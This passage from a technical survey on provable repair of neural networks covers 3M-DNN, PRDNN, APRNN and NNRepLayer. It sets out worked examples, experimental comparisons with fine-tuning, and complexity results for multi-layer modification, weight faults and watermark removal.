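Choosing the hidden layer's values in advance removes the products. The hidden-layer weights must then produce these values from (3, 4), and the output-layer weights must turn them into the right label. Each task changes only one layer, so each is an ordinary verification query.

Refaeli and Katz call the layer where they cut the network a *separation layer*. For the small network, with a tie accepted as before, four choices of hidden values give these costs in the L∞ norm:

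| Hidden values (h1, h2) | Change to hidden layer | Change to output layer | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), as in the original | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1.5) | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 2) | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| (0, 0) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |

3M-DNN has to search for a good row in such a table. It works as follows:

1. Run the original network on every listed input and record the values in the separation layers.
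2. Propose a shift for each separation layer, and add it to the recorded values to get the targets.
3. For each part of the network, find the smallest single-layer change that turns its inputs into its targets. All parts except the last must hit their targets exactly, while the last only has to produce the required labels.
4. Combine the costs, by adding them for the L1 norm or taking the largest for L∞. Keep the result if it is the best so far, and return to step 2 until time runs out.

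Step 2 applies the same shift to every listed input. This keeps the search space small but rules out repairs that would move the hidden values of two inputs in different directions. Step 3 uses the method of Goldberger and colleagues, with Marabou as the verifier.

The shifts come from a grid with a fixed step size, which 3M-DNN can search in three ways. Random search picks grid points at random. Greedy search starts with no shift, computes the size of the weight change that each neighbouring grid point requires, and moves to the point with the smallest. Monte Carlo tree search also moves from neighbour to neighbour, but before each move it simulates random sequences of further steps, which helps it pass through points that require large changes to reach points that require small ones.

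The small network shows why that can be necessary. With a step of 0.5, greedy search starts at (0, 2) and moves to (0.5, 2), the only neighbour with an objective value below 1. None of the neighbours of (0.5, 2) has a lower value, so the search can reach the best point, (0, 0), only if its tie-breaking rule happens to lead there. The direct route, lowering h2 in four steps, brings no improvement until the last step.

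### Which parts of the result are minimal

If the verifier is sound, every change 3M-DNN returns corrects all the listed inputs. The change to each part is also minimal for the chosen targets and layer, up to the tolerance of the binary search. The total change may not be minimal, because a different cut, a target between grid points, or a grid point the search never reached might give a smaller one.

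In the paper's example, a network has one input and three hidden layers. A neuron in the second hidden layer has the value 0.01, which the next layer multiplies by 1,000. The outputs are 11 and −11, and the repair must make the second output exceed the first by at least 0.1. If only one layer changes, the smallest possible repair has an L1 norm of 2.21. If the neuron's target value is 0 instead of 0.01, a change of 0.01 before the cut and 2.1 after it is enough, for a total of 2.11.

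Refaeli and Katz point out that 2.11 is the minimal change only for this target, and that another target needs a smaller one. Raising the value from 0.01 to 0.03 requires a change of 0.02. The neuron it feeds then rises from 10 to 30, so changing that neuron's outgoing weight has more effect, and moving the weight from 1 to −1.07 completes the repair. The total change is 2.09. A grid with a step of 0.5, the size they used in their experiments, contains neither target.

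### Two layers against one

Refaeli and Katz used an MNIST classifier with six hidden layers of 20 neurons each, split into two parts at the fourth hidden layer. They measured weight changes with the L∞ norm. For the main comparison, they ran 2,000 repairs of one input and 2,000 of two inputs, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The single-layer method could change only the output layer, while the two-layer method, which used greedy search, could change the last layer of each part.

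| Inputs to correct | Layers changed | Average change | Largest change | Average accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output layer | 0.0307 | 0.1875 | 93.94% |
| 1 | Two layers | 0.0305 | 0.1699 | 93.97% |
| 2 | Output layer | 0.0464 | 0.2080 | 91.63% |
| 2 | Two layers | 0.0459 | 0.2041 | 91.78% |

Refaeli and Katz describe the two-layer results as superior, but the average change shrank by only about 1%. The two-layer search starts from the single-layer repair, where there is no shift, so the first part of the network stays as it is and only the output layer changes. The averages suggest that the search rarely got far from this starting point.

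Computing time may explain this. A separation layer with 20 neurons gives each grid point 40 neighbours, and the search must compute a minimal change for both parts of the network at each neighbour. If one neighbour takes 25 seconds, a single greedy step uses up the whole 1,000 seconds. The single-layer method usually finished within a minute.

The choice of layer seems to matter more than the number of layers. In a separate experiment with 100 single-input repairs, the tool could apparently choose which layer to change within each part, and greedy search averaged 0.0133, less than half of 0.0305. The inputs were different but probably not much easier, because two-input repairs in the same experiment, again limited to the last layers, averaged 0.0463, almost the same as in the table. Refaeli and Katz didn't test a single-layer method with a free choice of layer, so such a method may do just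 as well.

In the same experiment, Monte Carlo tree search averaged 0.0139 on single inputs, about the same as greedy search. Random search averaged 0.152 and left the network 69% accurate, compared with 94% for the other two.

Refaeli and Katz also repaired one input by changing three layers, with a time limit of one hour. They found a repair with a change of 0.251, larger than any of the 2,000 single-input repairs that changed only the output layer. Allowing more layers to change can never increase the smallest possible change, so unless this input was unusually difficult, the search missed a much smaller repair. They attribute the result to the larger search space.

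*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025) includes 3M-DNN in its comparison, but sets the tool to fix only one part of each network because the verifier requires so much computation. Its results therefore don't test changing several layers together.

### A harder class of problems

Complexity theory suggests that better engineering won't fully remove this difficulty. If only the output layer may change and the target labels are fixed, finding the minimal modification is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If one hidden layer may change, the problem is an ordinary verification query, which is in NP. Changing several layers introduces products of unknowns, and the natural class for such problems is ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals.

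*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) defines ∃ℝ through statements of the form "there are real numbers x1, …, xn such that φ", where φ combines polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". A problem is in ∃ℝ if it can be translated in polynomial time into the question of whether such a statement is true. A problem in ∃ℝ is ∃ℝ-complete if every other problem in ∃ℝ can be translated into it in the same way.

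The class ∃ℝ contains all of NP, and every problem in it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers expect ∃ℝ to be larger than NP, though no one has proved it. Problems in NP have short certificates, but the solution of a polynomial system may be an irrational number such as √2, or a number with exponentially many digits. Highly optimised SAT and MILP solvers are available for many NP-complete problems. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, note that no comparable general-purpose solvers exist for ∃ℝ-complete problems, and that the known exact algorithms are too slow for large instances.

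### How weights encode polynomial equations

Wurm gives each stored weight an interval and asks whether some choice of weights and some allowed input lead to a bad output. To prove this problem ∃ℝ-complete, he starts from one that others had proved ∃ℝ-complete. In that earlier problem, the unknowns lie between 1/2 and 2, and every constraint has the form a + b = c or a·b = 1.

These two forms are enough to build any polynomial. Subtracting 1/(x + 1) from 1/x gives 1/(x² + x). Inverting this and subtracting x gives x². Squares then give products, since x·y = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. Some rescaling keeps every value in range.

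Wurm's network has one input, fixed at 1, and no activation functions:

- For each unknown a, a weight on an edge from the input to a node v_a. The node's value equals the weight, because the input is 1.
- For each constraint a + b = c, the linear condition v_a + v_b = v_c in the definition of a bad output.
- For each constraint a·b = 1, a new weight q on two edges. One edge runs from v_a to a node m, so m = q·v_a. The other runs from the input to a node o, so o = q. The definition of a bad output requires o = v_b and m = 1.

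The condition o = v_b implies q = b, and m = 1 then gives a·b = 1. A bad output is therefore possible exactly when the original constraints have a solution.

The constraints a + a = c and a·c = 1 together imply 2a² = 1, so the only solution in range is a = 1/√2 and c = √2. The corresponding network has three uncertain weights and exactly one fault, at (1/√2, √2, √2).

Restricting the weights to narrow intervals doesn't make the problem easier, because the problem the reduction starts from is ∃ℝ-complete even when each unknown must lie in its own short interval. Adding ReLUs doesn't make it easier either, because every value in the construction is positive and ReLUs leave positive values unchanged.

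With the input fixed, the question is whether some weights within given bounds produce the required output. 3M-DNN tries to answer the same kind of question for one listed input. But the proof needs q on two edges, one to form the product and one so that the output condition can depend on q, whereas Refaeli and Katz's classifier, like any fully connected network, uses each weight once. If the specification can include linear equations between weights, two weights set equal can replace q. Otherwise, the case of independent weights remains open.

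Listing several inputs also reuses weights, because all the inputs pass through the same network. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proves the result in its title for specially designed architectures. Bertschinger and colleagues extended it to ordinary fully connected networks with two input neurons, one hidden layer of ReLUs and two output neurons. For these networks, deciding whether any weights fit a list of data points exactly is ∃ℝ-complete, even though each weight belongs to a single edge.

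This is strong evidence that multi-layer modification is hard in general, but it doesn't show how hard the problem that 3M-DNN addresses is. Bertschinger and colleagues require exact output values, while a repair usually needs only the right label to score highest. They also put no limit on how far the weights may move. With a single output, the training problem is only NP-complete.

Wurm also classifies the certifier's problem, which is to decide whether every allowed output is safe for all weights in their intervals. For ReLU networks, this problem is complete for ∀ℝ, the class of the corresponding "for all" statements. He concludes that certifying a network against weight faults requires methods from polynomial optimisation, such as splitting the weight intervals and bounding each piece. Practical checkers for weight faults either restrict the problem or leave some queries undecided.

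### Repair, watermark removal and rounding

Wurm proves only upper bounds on the difficulty of repair and watermark removal. His repair problem allows at most k weights to change and requires the property to hold for every input in a set, so it is region repair.

| Problem | Proved | Conjectured or open |
|---|---|---|
| Some weights in their intervals give a bad output | ∃ℝ-complete if weights can repeat | Hardness if each weight appears once |
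| Region repair, new weights on a finite grid | In Σ₂ᵖ | Conjecture: complete for Σ₂ᵖ |
| Region repair, any real weights | In ∃∀ℝ | Conjecture: complete for ∃∀ℝ |
| Watermark removal, weights with limited digits | In Σ₂ᵖ | Conjecture: complete for Σ₂ᵖ |

Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP. It contains problems of deciding whether some short object passes a test against every possible challenge. Region repair on a grid is such a problem, because one can guess the new weights and then run an ordinary verification query on the repaired network. ∃∀ℝ is the counterpart for real numbers, with statements of the form "there are real numbers such that, for all other real numbers, φ holds".

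Rounding the weights to a grid therefore moves the repair problem from one hierarchy of classes to another, and it can also change the answer. For example, the network built from a + a = c and a·c = 1 has one fault over the real numbers but none on any grid of fractions, because √2 is irrational. Bertschinger and colleagues show that the same issue arises in training, where some lists of whole-number data points can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights.

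According to Wurm, repair tools usually search over real numbers and then round the result. The rounded network may no longer satisfy the property, so it needs to be verified again. But if no repair exists over the real numbers, none exists on any grid within the same limits. Wurm recommends stating whether a tool solves the repair problem over the real numbers or on a grid.

For a finite list of inputs, restricting the weights to a grid puts multi-layer modification back in NP, because one can guess the weights and run the network on each input. SAT and MILP solvers then apply again in principle, though the search isn't necessarily fast. Rounding matters less in ordinary verification, where the weights are constants. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that with linear conditions and a fixed precision, the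 problem is NP-complete, just as it is with exact fractions.

Wurm's version of watermark removal gives the attacker more freedom than Goldberger and colleagues' version does. The attacker may substitute any network up to a given size, as long as it agrees exactly with the original on all normal inputs and gets at least one watermark wrong. A verifier that compares two networks can show that one substitute fails, but this doesn't rule out the others.

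A real thief needs good accuracy but not exact agreement, and must remove enough watermarks to make the ownership check fail. Wurm considers an attacker who makes small changes to the existing weights more realistic, and expects that version of the problem to be harder because it involves products of unknowns.

### Random noise on the weights

A worst-case proof might depend on finely tuned weights that would never occur in practice. If so, a little random noise would make the hard cases easy. Researchers use this reasoning to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice, although some linear programs make it extremely slow. Small random changes to a slow program almost always produce one that the method solves quickly.

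*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) rules out a similar guarantee for verification. In its model, an adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) then shifts every weight and bias independently, and the results are rounded to a fine grid. If a sound and complete verifier ran in polynomial expected time on every network perturbed this way, every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm with a small chance of error, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer.

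The proof translates a 3-SAT formula with m clauces into a network with four ReLUs per clause. The network's maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. It is NP-hard, by an earlier theorem, to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which at least 10% of the clauses fail under every assignment. The maximum output is m/3 for the first kind and at most 0.3·m for the second, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

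The noise affects up to 14m + 4 weights and biases, and its total effect also grows in proportion to m. But at this noise level, the effect stays below m/60 with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8), so one can almost always tell from the verifier's answer which kind of formula it was. If the formulas differed by only one clause, the margin would stay constant while the noise's total effect grew with the network. In Soltanalian's simulations of that case, making the network 128 times larger reduced the noise level his bound allowed by a factor of about 136.

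In this model, the noise is added before verification starts, so the weights are constant and only the input is unknown, whereas in Wurm's problem the weights are still unknown when the solver starts. Soltanalian's theorem concerns networks designed by an adversary, and he says it doesn't predict running times on trained ones. The theorem doesn't rule out fast verification when few neurons are unstable.

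## PRDNN and APRNN: repair by linear programming

Repairing only the output layer is an LP, but repairing a single hidden layer is a verification query. Neither problem contains products of unknowns, so the extra difficulty comes from the ReLUs that follow the changed weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur remove that difficulty by repairing a slightly different kind of network, which lets their tool, PRDNN, repair any single layer with an LP.

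### Two jobs for every weight

Fix the input of the small two-input network at (3, 4) and change only w4. The first hidden neuron is inactive, so

y1 = −ReLU(4·w4 + 2).

As w4 falls from zero, y1 rises in a straight line from −2. At w4 = −0.5 the second neuron switches off, and y1 stays at zero as w4 falls further. In a deep network, changing an early weight shifts the sums entering every later neuron, and each of those neurons may cross zero at a different point, so the output changes slope many times as a single weight moves.

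The bends appear because each weight both helps determine which ReLUs are active and scales the values that pass through them. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these two roles by using two copies of the weights, and call the result a *decoupled network*. One copy, the activation channel, runs on the input like the original network and determines which ReLUs are active. The other copy, the value channel, computes the output. If the matching neuron in the activation channel is active, a neuron in the value channel passes its sum on unchanged, even if the sum is negative. Otherwise it outputs zero.

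The two copies start out identical, so the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. The repair edits one layer of the value channel and leaves the activation channel unchanged. For the input (3, 4), the second neuron stays on for any value of w4, so y1 = −(4·w4 + 2) is a linear function of w4.

The same holds at any depth. As in the encoding of Goldberger and colleagues, the sums in the edited layer are linear in its weights for a fixed input. Every later ReLU multiplies by a fixed 0 or 1, and every later weight is a constant. The output is therefore

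N′(x) = N(x) + J·Δ,

where Δ lists the weight changes and J, the Jacobian, contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. For an ordinary network this formula is only an approximation near Δ = 0, but here it is exact for every Δ. Standard machine-learning software can compute J. Any linear condition on the outputs, such as "label 1 scores higher than label 2", becomes a linear condition on Δ. An LP solver can then find the smallest Δ in the L1 or L∞ norm, or prove that none exists.

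This also works for curved activation functions. For tanh, the value neuron uses the tangent to the curve at the point the activation channel computed, which is also a straight line. The verifier-based method of Goldberger and colleagues relies on Marabou and can't handle such functions exactly.

The repair is smallest only among changes to the value channel, which are not the same as changes to the ordinary network. To put label 1 ahead by 0.1 on the input (3, 4), the hidden layer of the ordinary network must change by 0.721 in the L∞ norm. In the decoupled network, a change of 0.293 is enough, because the second value neuron can fall to −0.05 instead of stopping at zero.

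### The paper's example

Sotoudeh and Thakur work through a network with one input, three hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The first hidden neuron is active only for negative inputs. For inputs from 0 to 2 the network computes

y = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1),

which gives −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repair has to achieve

−1 ≤ N′(0.5) ≤ −0.8
−0.2 ≤ N′(1.5) ≤ 0.

There are four unknowns. Δ1, Δ2 and Δ3 are the changes to the weights from the input to the three hidden neurons, and Δ4 is the change to the third neuron's bias. At x = 0.5 only the second neuron is active, and at x = 1.5 the second and third are, so

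N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5·Δ2
N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5·Δ2 + 1.5·Δ3 + Δ4.

The first requirement means that Δ2 lies between 0.6 and 1. A larger Δ2 lowers N′(1.5) further, so the best choice is 0.6. The second requirement then becomes 1.5·Δ3 + Δ4 ≥ 1.7. A unit of Δ3 contributes 1.5 times as much as a unit of Δ4, so the solver uses Δ3 alone and sets it to 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.133. The smallest repair in the L1 norm is (0, 0.6, 1.133, 0), with a total of about 1.733.

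To check it, substitute the new weights. The second value neuron now computes 1.6·x and the third 2.133·x − 1:

N′(0.5) = −0.8
N′(1.5) = −2.4 + 3.2 − 1 = −0.2

Both values lie exactly on the edge of what is allowed. In an ordinary network with the same weights, the third neuron would switch on at x ≈ 0.47 instead of x = 1. At x = 0.5 it would add 0.067 to the output, making it −0.733, which would break the first requirement.

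### From points to polytopes

A polytope is a region with flat sides, such as a line segment, a polygon or a box. To repair a network at every point in a polytope, PRDNN divides the polytope into *linear regions*, pieces on which the set of active ReLUs stays the same. It then imposes the output requirement at the vertices (corners) of every piece and solves the same kind of LP as before.

The corners are enough because the repaired network is still linear on each piece. The repair doesn't change the activation channel, so the pieces stay where they were. A linear function on a polytope takes its largest and smallest values at corners, so if the corners of a piece meet a set of linear conditions, every other point in the piece does too.

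Suppose the example network must output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The third neuron switches on at x = 1, so there are two pieces, [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5]. The point 1 appears twice, once as the end of each piece, because the repaired function may take different values on the two sides. The constraints are

−0.8 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5·Δ2 ≤ −0.4 (at 0.5)
−0.8 ≤ −1 − Δ2 ≤ −0.4 (at 1, from the left)
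−0.8 ≤ −1 − Δ2 + Δ3 + Δ4 ≤ −0.4 (at 1, from the right)
−0.8 ≤ −1 − 1.5·Δ2 + 1.5·Δ3 + Δ4 ≤ −0.4 (at 1.5)

The first line requires Δ2 ≥ −0.2 and the second requires Δ2 ≤ −0.2, so Δ2 is −0.2. With the other changes at zero, the four outputs are −0.4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.7. (The paper prints the third line without Δ3 and Δ4, but the answer is the same.)

Listing the regions is the bottleneck. Sotoudeh and Thakur expect a network with m neurons to have on the order of mⁿ regions in an n-dimensional polytope, and exponentially many in the worst case. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 ReLUs, this estimate gives roughly 90,000 regions in a plane and 2.4 trillion in a five-dimensional polytope. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repair networks only on lines and planes, for which they already had an efficient way to list the regions.

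### Three experiments against fine-tuning

The first experiment uses SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters, cut down to nine classes. It labels 93.6% of ordinary photographs correctly but only 18.6% of a collection of *natural adversarial examples*, unaltered photographs that image classifiers commonly get wrong. The second experiment uses an MNIST classifier whose accuracy falls from 96.5% to about 20% when fog covers the digits. The repair set consists of lines, each running from a clean image to its foggy version, so the repair must hold for every density of fog in between. The third uses an ACAS Xu network that violates the property about large vertical separation after "weak left". PRDNN repairs it on ten randomly chosen planes through the five-dimensional input space.

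The table shows results for the largest repair set in each experiment. Losses and gains are in percentage points. The photographs and the digits each have two fine-tuning rows, one for each choice of settings.

| Repair set | Method | Time | Accuracy lost on other inputs | Gain on similar faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 752 photographs | PRDNN, best layer | 8 min 28 s | 5.3 | – |
| 752 photographs | Fine-tuning, first setting | 1 h 22 min | 15.4 | – |
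| 752 photographs | Fine-tuning, second setting | 2 h 33 min | 13.4 | – |
| 100 lines of foggy digits | PRDNN, layer 2 | 10 min 56 s | 2.4 | 42.9 |
| 100 lines of foggy digits | PRDNN, layer 3 | 18 s | 5.9 | 46.0 |
| 100 lines of foggy digits | Fine-tuning, first setting | 3 s | 31.4 | 37.7 |
| 100 lines of foggy digits | Fine-tuning, second setting | 2 s | 3.2 | 60.0 |
| 10 planes, ACAS Xu | PRDNN, last layer | 21 s | 0 | 94.7 |
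| 10 planes, ACAS Xu | Fine-tuning | 1 h 18 min, unfinished | 11.9 | 96 |

On the photographs, both methods corrected the whole repair set, and PRDNN lost less accuracy. But the comparison favors PRDNN, because Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten different layers and report the one that lost the least accuracy, as measured on the same 500 or so test images. Repairing the worst layer lowered accuracy by 58.8 points. A user would have to repair all the layers in turn to find the best one, which took 4 hours and 10 minutes, longer than either fine-tuning run. The later layers consistently did better, so a user could reasonably try those first. For two of the ten layers, the solver proved that no repair of the value channel exists, and for another it ran out of time.

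Fine-tuning only one layer and stopping early did not reduce accuracy on other photographs, but it left at least 72% of the repair set misclassified.

On the foggy digits, the better fine-tuning setting beat the layer-3 repair on both measures. It also gained 17 points more than the layer-2 repair but did slightly more damage. With only 10 lines, the layer-2 repair did better on both measures, gaining 30.7 points and losing 1.3, while the better fine-tuning setting gained 27.5 and lost 8.3. The other setting lost 56 points with 10 lines and never converged with 50. PRDNN therefore seems most useful when there are few examples or no time to search for good fine-tuning settings. Its guarantee also covers each whole line, whereas fine-tuning uses only sampled points.

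PRDNN's clearest success is on ACAS Xu, where it fixed 5,176 of 5,466 other violations and broke none of 5,466 correct inputs. Fine-tuning broke 650 of the correct inputs and raised the number of errors on its own repair points from 3 to 181. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, the method of Goldberger and colleagues repaired only three points of this network after a few days, while the ten planes contain more than 150,000 corners. However, PRDNN could repair only the last layer, and the proof covers only the ten planes, not the full input space.

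There may also be a gap in that proof. The property allows either "clear of conflict" or "weak left", and an LP can't express "either". Sotoudeh and Thakur write that, at each corner, they required whichever of the two the original network had preferred. If two corners of one piece get different requirements, meeting them doesn't guarantee that the property holds throughout the piece. Suppose the two permitted advisories and a forbidden one score 0, 10 and 1 at one corner, and 10, 0 and 1 at another. The lowest score wins, so both corners satisfy the property, but halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 1, and the forbidden advisory wins. Requiring the same permitted advisory at every corner of a piece would close the gap.

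### No longer a standard network

The repaired network needs both channels, so it no longer has the original architecture. The slowdown is modest. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) measured 0.35 seconds for the repaired network on a batch of 10,000 digits, compared with 0.2 seconds for the original. A greater inconvenience is that software for ordinary networks, including most verifiers, can't process a decoupled network without changes.

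The repaired function can also jump. In the point repair above, the third neuron still switches on at x = 1, but its value there is now 1.133 instead of zero. The output leaps from −1.6 to −0.467. An ordinary ReLU network can't do this, because each ReLU starts from zero. In a classifier, such a jump may do little harm. In a controller, it means that a tiny change in a sensor reading can cause a sudden movement, and for this reason Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, rule out PRDNN for robots. (They add that it can't handle networks with more than three inputs. That limit comes from listing regions and doesn't apply to point repair, as the SqueezeNet experiment shows.)

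### APRNN: constraints instead of a second copy

APRNN, by Tao, Thakur and colleagues, keeps a single set of weights and adds constraints to the LP that stop the ReLUs from flipping. If a neuron is active at a listed input, its sum must stay at or above zero after the repair, and if it is inactive, its sum must stay below zero. Each ReLU then again multiplies its input by a fixed 0 or 1, so the output is linear in the weights of the edited layer.

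For the example network, with the same four unknowns, the third neuron has to stay off at x = 0.5. This adds the constraint

0.5·(1 + Δ3) − 1 + Δ4 ≤ 0.

The earlier solution violates it. The new optimum is Δ2 = 0.6, Δ3 = 1.2 and Δ4 = −0.1, so the third neuron becomes ReLU(2.2·x − 1.1) and switches on exactly at x = 0.5. The outputs are still −0.8 and −0.2. The L1 size rises from 1.733 to 1.9, but the result is an ordinary, continuous network.

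Sometimes no solution satisfies the constraints. In the small two-input network, the second hidden neuron is the only active one at (3, 4), and it counts against label 1. If the second neuron can't go below zero and the first has to stay off, no change to the hidden-layer weights can put label 1 strictly ahead. APRNN therefore lets the biases change as well, in the edited layer and in every layer after it. Because biases are only added, this creates no products of unknowns. With the biases free to change, a change of 0.228 per parameter puts label 1 ahead by 0.1.

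A user can also choose a different pattern of active neurons, because APRNN takes the pattern from a *reference point* that need not be the listed input. Tao and colleagues give an example with three inputs, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, in one linear region. The outputs have to be at most 0.4, at least 0.5 and at most 0.5, respectively. PRDNN never moves the regions, so the outputs stay on a straight line. The middle output is then the average of the outer two and can't exceed 0.45, so PRDNN fails. APRNN finds a repair when the reference point for the first input is 1.5, which puts a bend between the inputs. However, finding good reference points requires a separate search, and a failed LP doesn't prove that the network has no repair.

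### Making a region linear

APRNN changes the network until each polytope lies inside a single linear region, instead of listing the regions. If a neuron's sum is linear on the polytope and has the same sign at every corner, it has that sign everywhere inside, so constraints at the corners are enough.

Tao and colleagues illustrate this with another one-input network:

y = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(0.5·x) − 0.5.

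For x from −1.5 to −0.5 the output should lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and for x from 1.5 to 3 between 0 and 0.4. Repairing only the four endpoints gives a network that is correct at 1.5 and 3 but outputs 0.532 at x = 2, where the second neuron switches on. APRNN avoids this by working in two stages:

1. It changes the first layer so that each interval has a single pattern of active neurons. The second neuron becomes ReLU(0.75·x − 2.25), which stays at zero up to x = 3, and the third becomes ReLU(0.333·x).
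2. It changes the output layer so that the endpoints meet the requirements. The output weights become 0.2, −0.5 and 0.6, and the bias becomes −0.2.

The outputs at −1.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 3 are now 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the function is linear on each interval. Deeper networks need more rounds of the first stage, which work forward through the layers. Each round solves an LP that minimises the changes in both the parameters and the network's outputs at the corners. APRNN changes several layers one after another, which avoids the products that 3M-DNN had to work around but doesn't give the smallest multi-layer change.

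The running time is polynomial in the size of the network and the number of corners, but a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners. For robustness to small changes in chosen pixels of an MNIST image, APRNN reached 16 pixels, or 65,536 corners, in 13,193 seconds. Repairing a network on a box that lets all 784 pixels vary requires a method that doesn't list corners.

### What APRNN achieved

Tao and colleagues first repaired three MNIST classifiers on 100 foggy digits each:

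| Layers × neurons per layer | Tool | Time | Accuracy lost on clean digits | Gain on other foggy digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | APRNN | 5 s | 1.3 | 31.5 |
| 3 × 100 | PRDNN | 187 s | 2.1 | 23.3 |
| 9 × 100 | APRNN | 92 s | 2.7 | 19.1 |
| 9 × 100 | PRDNN | 11 s | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| 9 × 200 | APRNN | 372 s | 1.4 | 24.7 |
| 9 × 200 | PRDNN | 15 s | 3.9 | 6.6 |

APRNN has better accuracy in every pair. However, the two tools edited different layers in the first and third networks, and the SqueezeNet results show how much the layer matters. The fairest comparison is the 9 × 100 network, where both tools started at the same layer. There, APRNN gained twice as much as PRDNN and lost less than a third as much, but took eight times as long.

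APRNN also scales to much larger image classifiers. It repaired ResNet152 (60 million parameters) and VGG19 (144 million) on 50 misclassified photographs at a time, in 32 to 61 minutes, losing at most 1.33 percentage points of accuracy on 50,000 ordinary images. PRDNN ran out of memory on both. In the fog experiments, the repair carried over only partly to versions of the same photographs with lighter or heavier fog, correcting the classification of 19% and 23% of them.

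In another test, Tao and colleagues took five misclassified foggy images of the digit 8 and rotated each to seven angles, from −30° to 30°. The repair had to guarantee that the network would classify every weighted blend of an image's seven versions as an 8. It took 59 seconds and didn't reduce accuracy on clean digits. The guarantee doesn't cover the angles in between, because blending an image at 0° with the same image at 10° overlays the two instead of producing the image at 5°. Accuracy on the five images, rotated in steps of 1°, still rose from 36% to 99%.

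On the same ACAS Xu network that PRDNN had repaired, APRNN could work with all five inputs. It repaired the network on 24 five-dimensional boxes in 56 seconds and removed all 169,625 violations in a separate test set. However, the repair also made about 1.7 million (0.6%) of 284 million previously safe test points unsafe. Tao and colleagues ruled out such damage in a second repair, which covered the whole input range of five safety properties. They divided this range into 27,600 simplices (the five-dimensional counterpart of triangles), and APRNN repaired the network on all of them in 102 seconds. The new network provably satisfies all five properties, but Tao and colleagues do not report how often its advice otherwise differs from the original's. One of the five properties is the "never the worst advisory" rule. Katz and colleagues had found violations of this rule acceptable, so part of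 the repair may enforce an unnecessary requirement.

APRNN does worse with activation functions that are mostly curved. Hardswish, for example, is straight only below −3 and above 3, so the constraints have to push every neuron's sum out of the range from −3 to 3. With 100 foggy digits in the repair set, a Hardswish network lost 25 points of accuracy on clean digits, and a network with GELU, the activation function in most transformers, lost 42. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, adapts architecture-preserving repair to transformers that classify images.

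### NNRepLayer: leaving the ReLUs free to flip

PRDNN and APRNN both fix the pattern of active ReLUs before the solver starts. NNRepLayer, a tool by Majd and colleagues, lets the solver determine the pattern as it runs. They apply it to the controller of a powered lower-leg prosthesis, a network with three hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons that predicts the ankle angle from motion sensors on the leg.

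NNRepLayer also changes only one layer, and describes the ReLUs from that layer onwards with the same kind of MILP constraints that Tjeng and colleagues used for verification. Every listed input needs its own binary variables. With 150 listed inputs, a layer of 32 neurons adds up to 4,800 of them. The program is

minimise the sum of (output − target)² over the listed inputs, plus δ
subject to the ReLU constraints,
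the safety condition on each listed input that it applies to,
and no weight or bias changing by more than δ.

Majd and colleagues don't assume that a small weight change will preserve behaviour, so they also minimise the squared error on the original training targets. This makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP). Its binary variables can also express constraints joined by "or", which neither LP method can.

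The experiments covered three conditions: a limit on the ankle angle, a limit on how fast it changes, and a rule that the ankle angle must stay either below 1° or above 3° when the thigh is at certain angles. The table gives average times over 50 runs and the share of violating samples that complied after the repair. The guarantee covers only the listed inputs.

| Condition | NNRepLayer | Retraining | Fine-tuning |
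|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle angle | 233 s, 99% | 127 s, 98% | 25 s, 97% |
| Rate of change | 112 s, 98% | 101 s, 98% | 8 s, 88% |
| Either below or above | 480 s, 93% | 180 s, 76% | 18 s, 72% |

Retraining did about as well as the MIQP for the first two conditions, although someone first had to relabel the violating samples by hand. The MIQP had a clear advantage only for the "or" condition. For that condition and the rate limit, changing the output layer alone gave no solution, so a hidden layer had to be edited. Controllers repaired for the angle and rate limits also stayed within those limits when a volunteer walked on the prosthesis for ten minutes.

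Repair times grow steeply with the size of the network. In a shorter paper on the same tool, *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) report six hours for a network with 64 neurons per layer. In 30 minutes, editing only ten selected neurons of the layer gave an objective value of 42.99, close to the full repair's 40.29. With 256 neurons per layer and 1,000 listed inputs, they stopped the solver after ten hours and kept the best solution so far, which satisfied every safety condition but was not proven optimal. APRNN repaired VGG19, a network with 144 million parameters, in about an hour, though for only 50 inputs and with the pattern of active neurons fixed.

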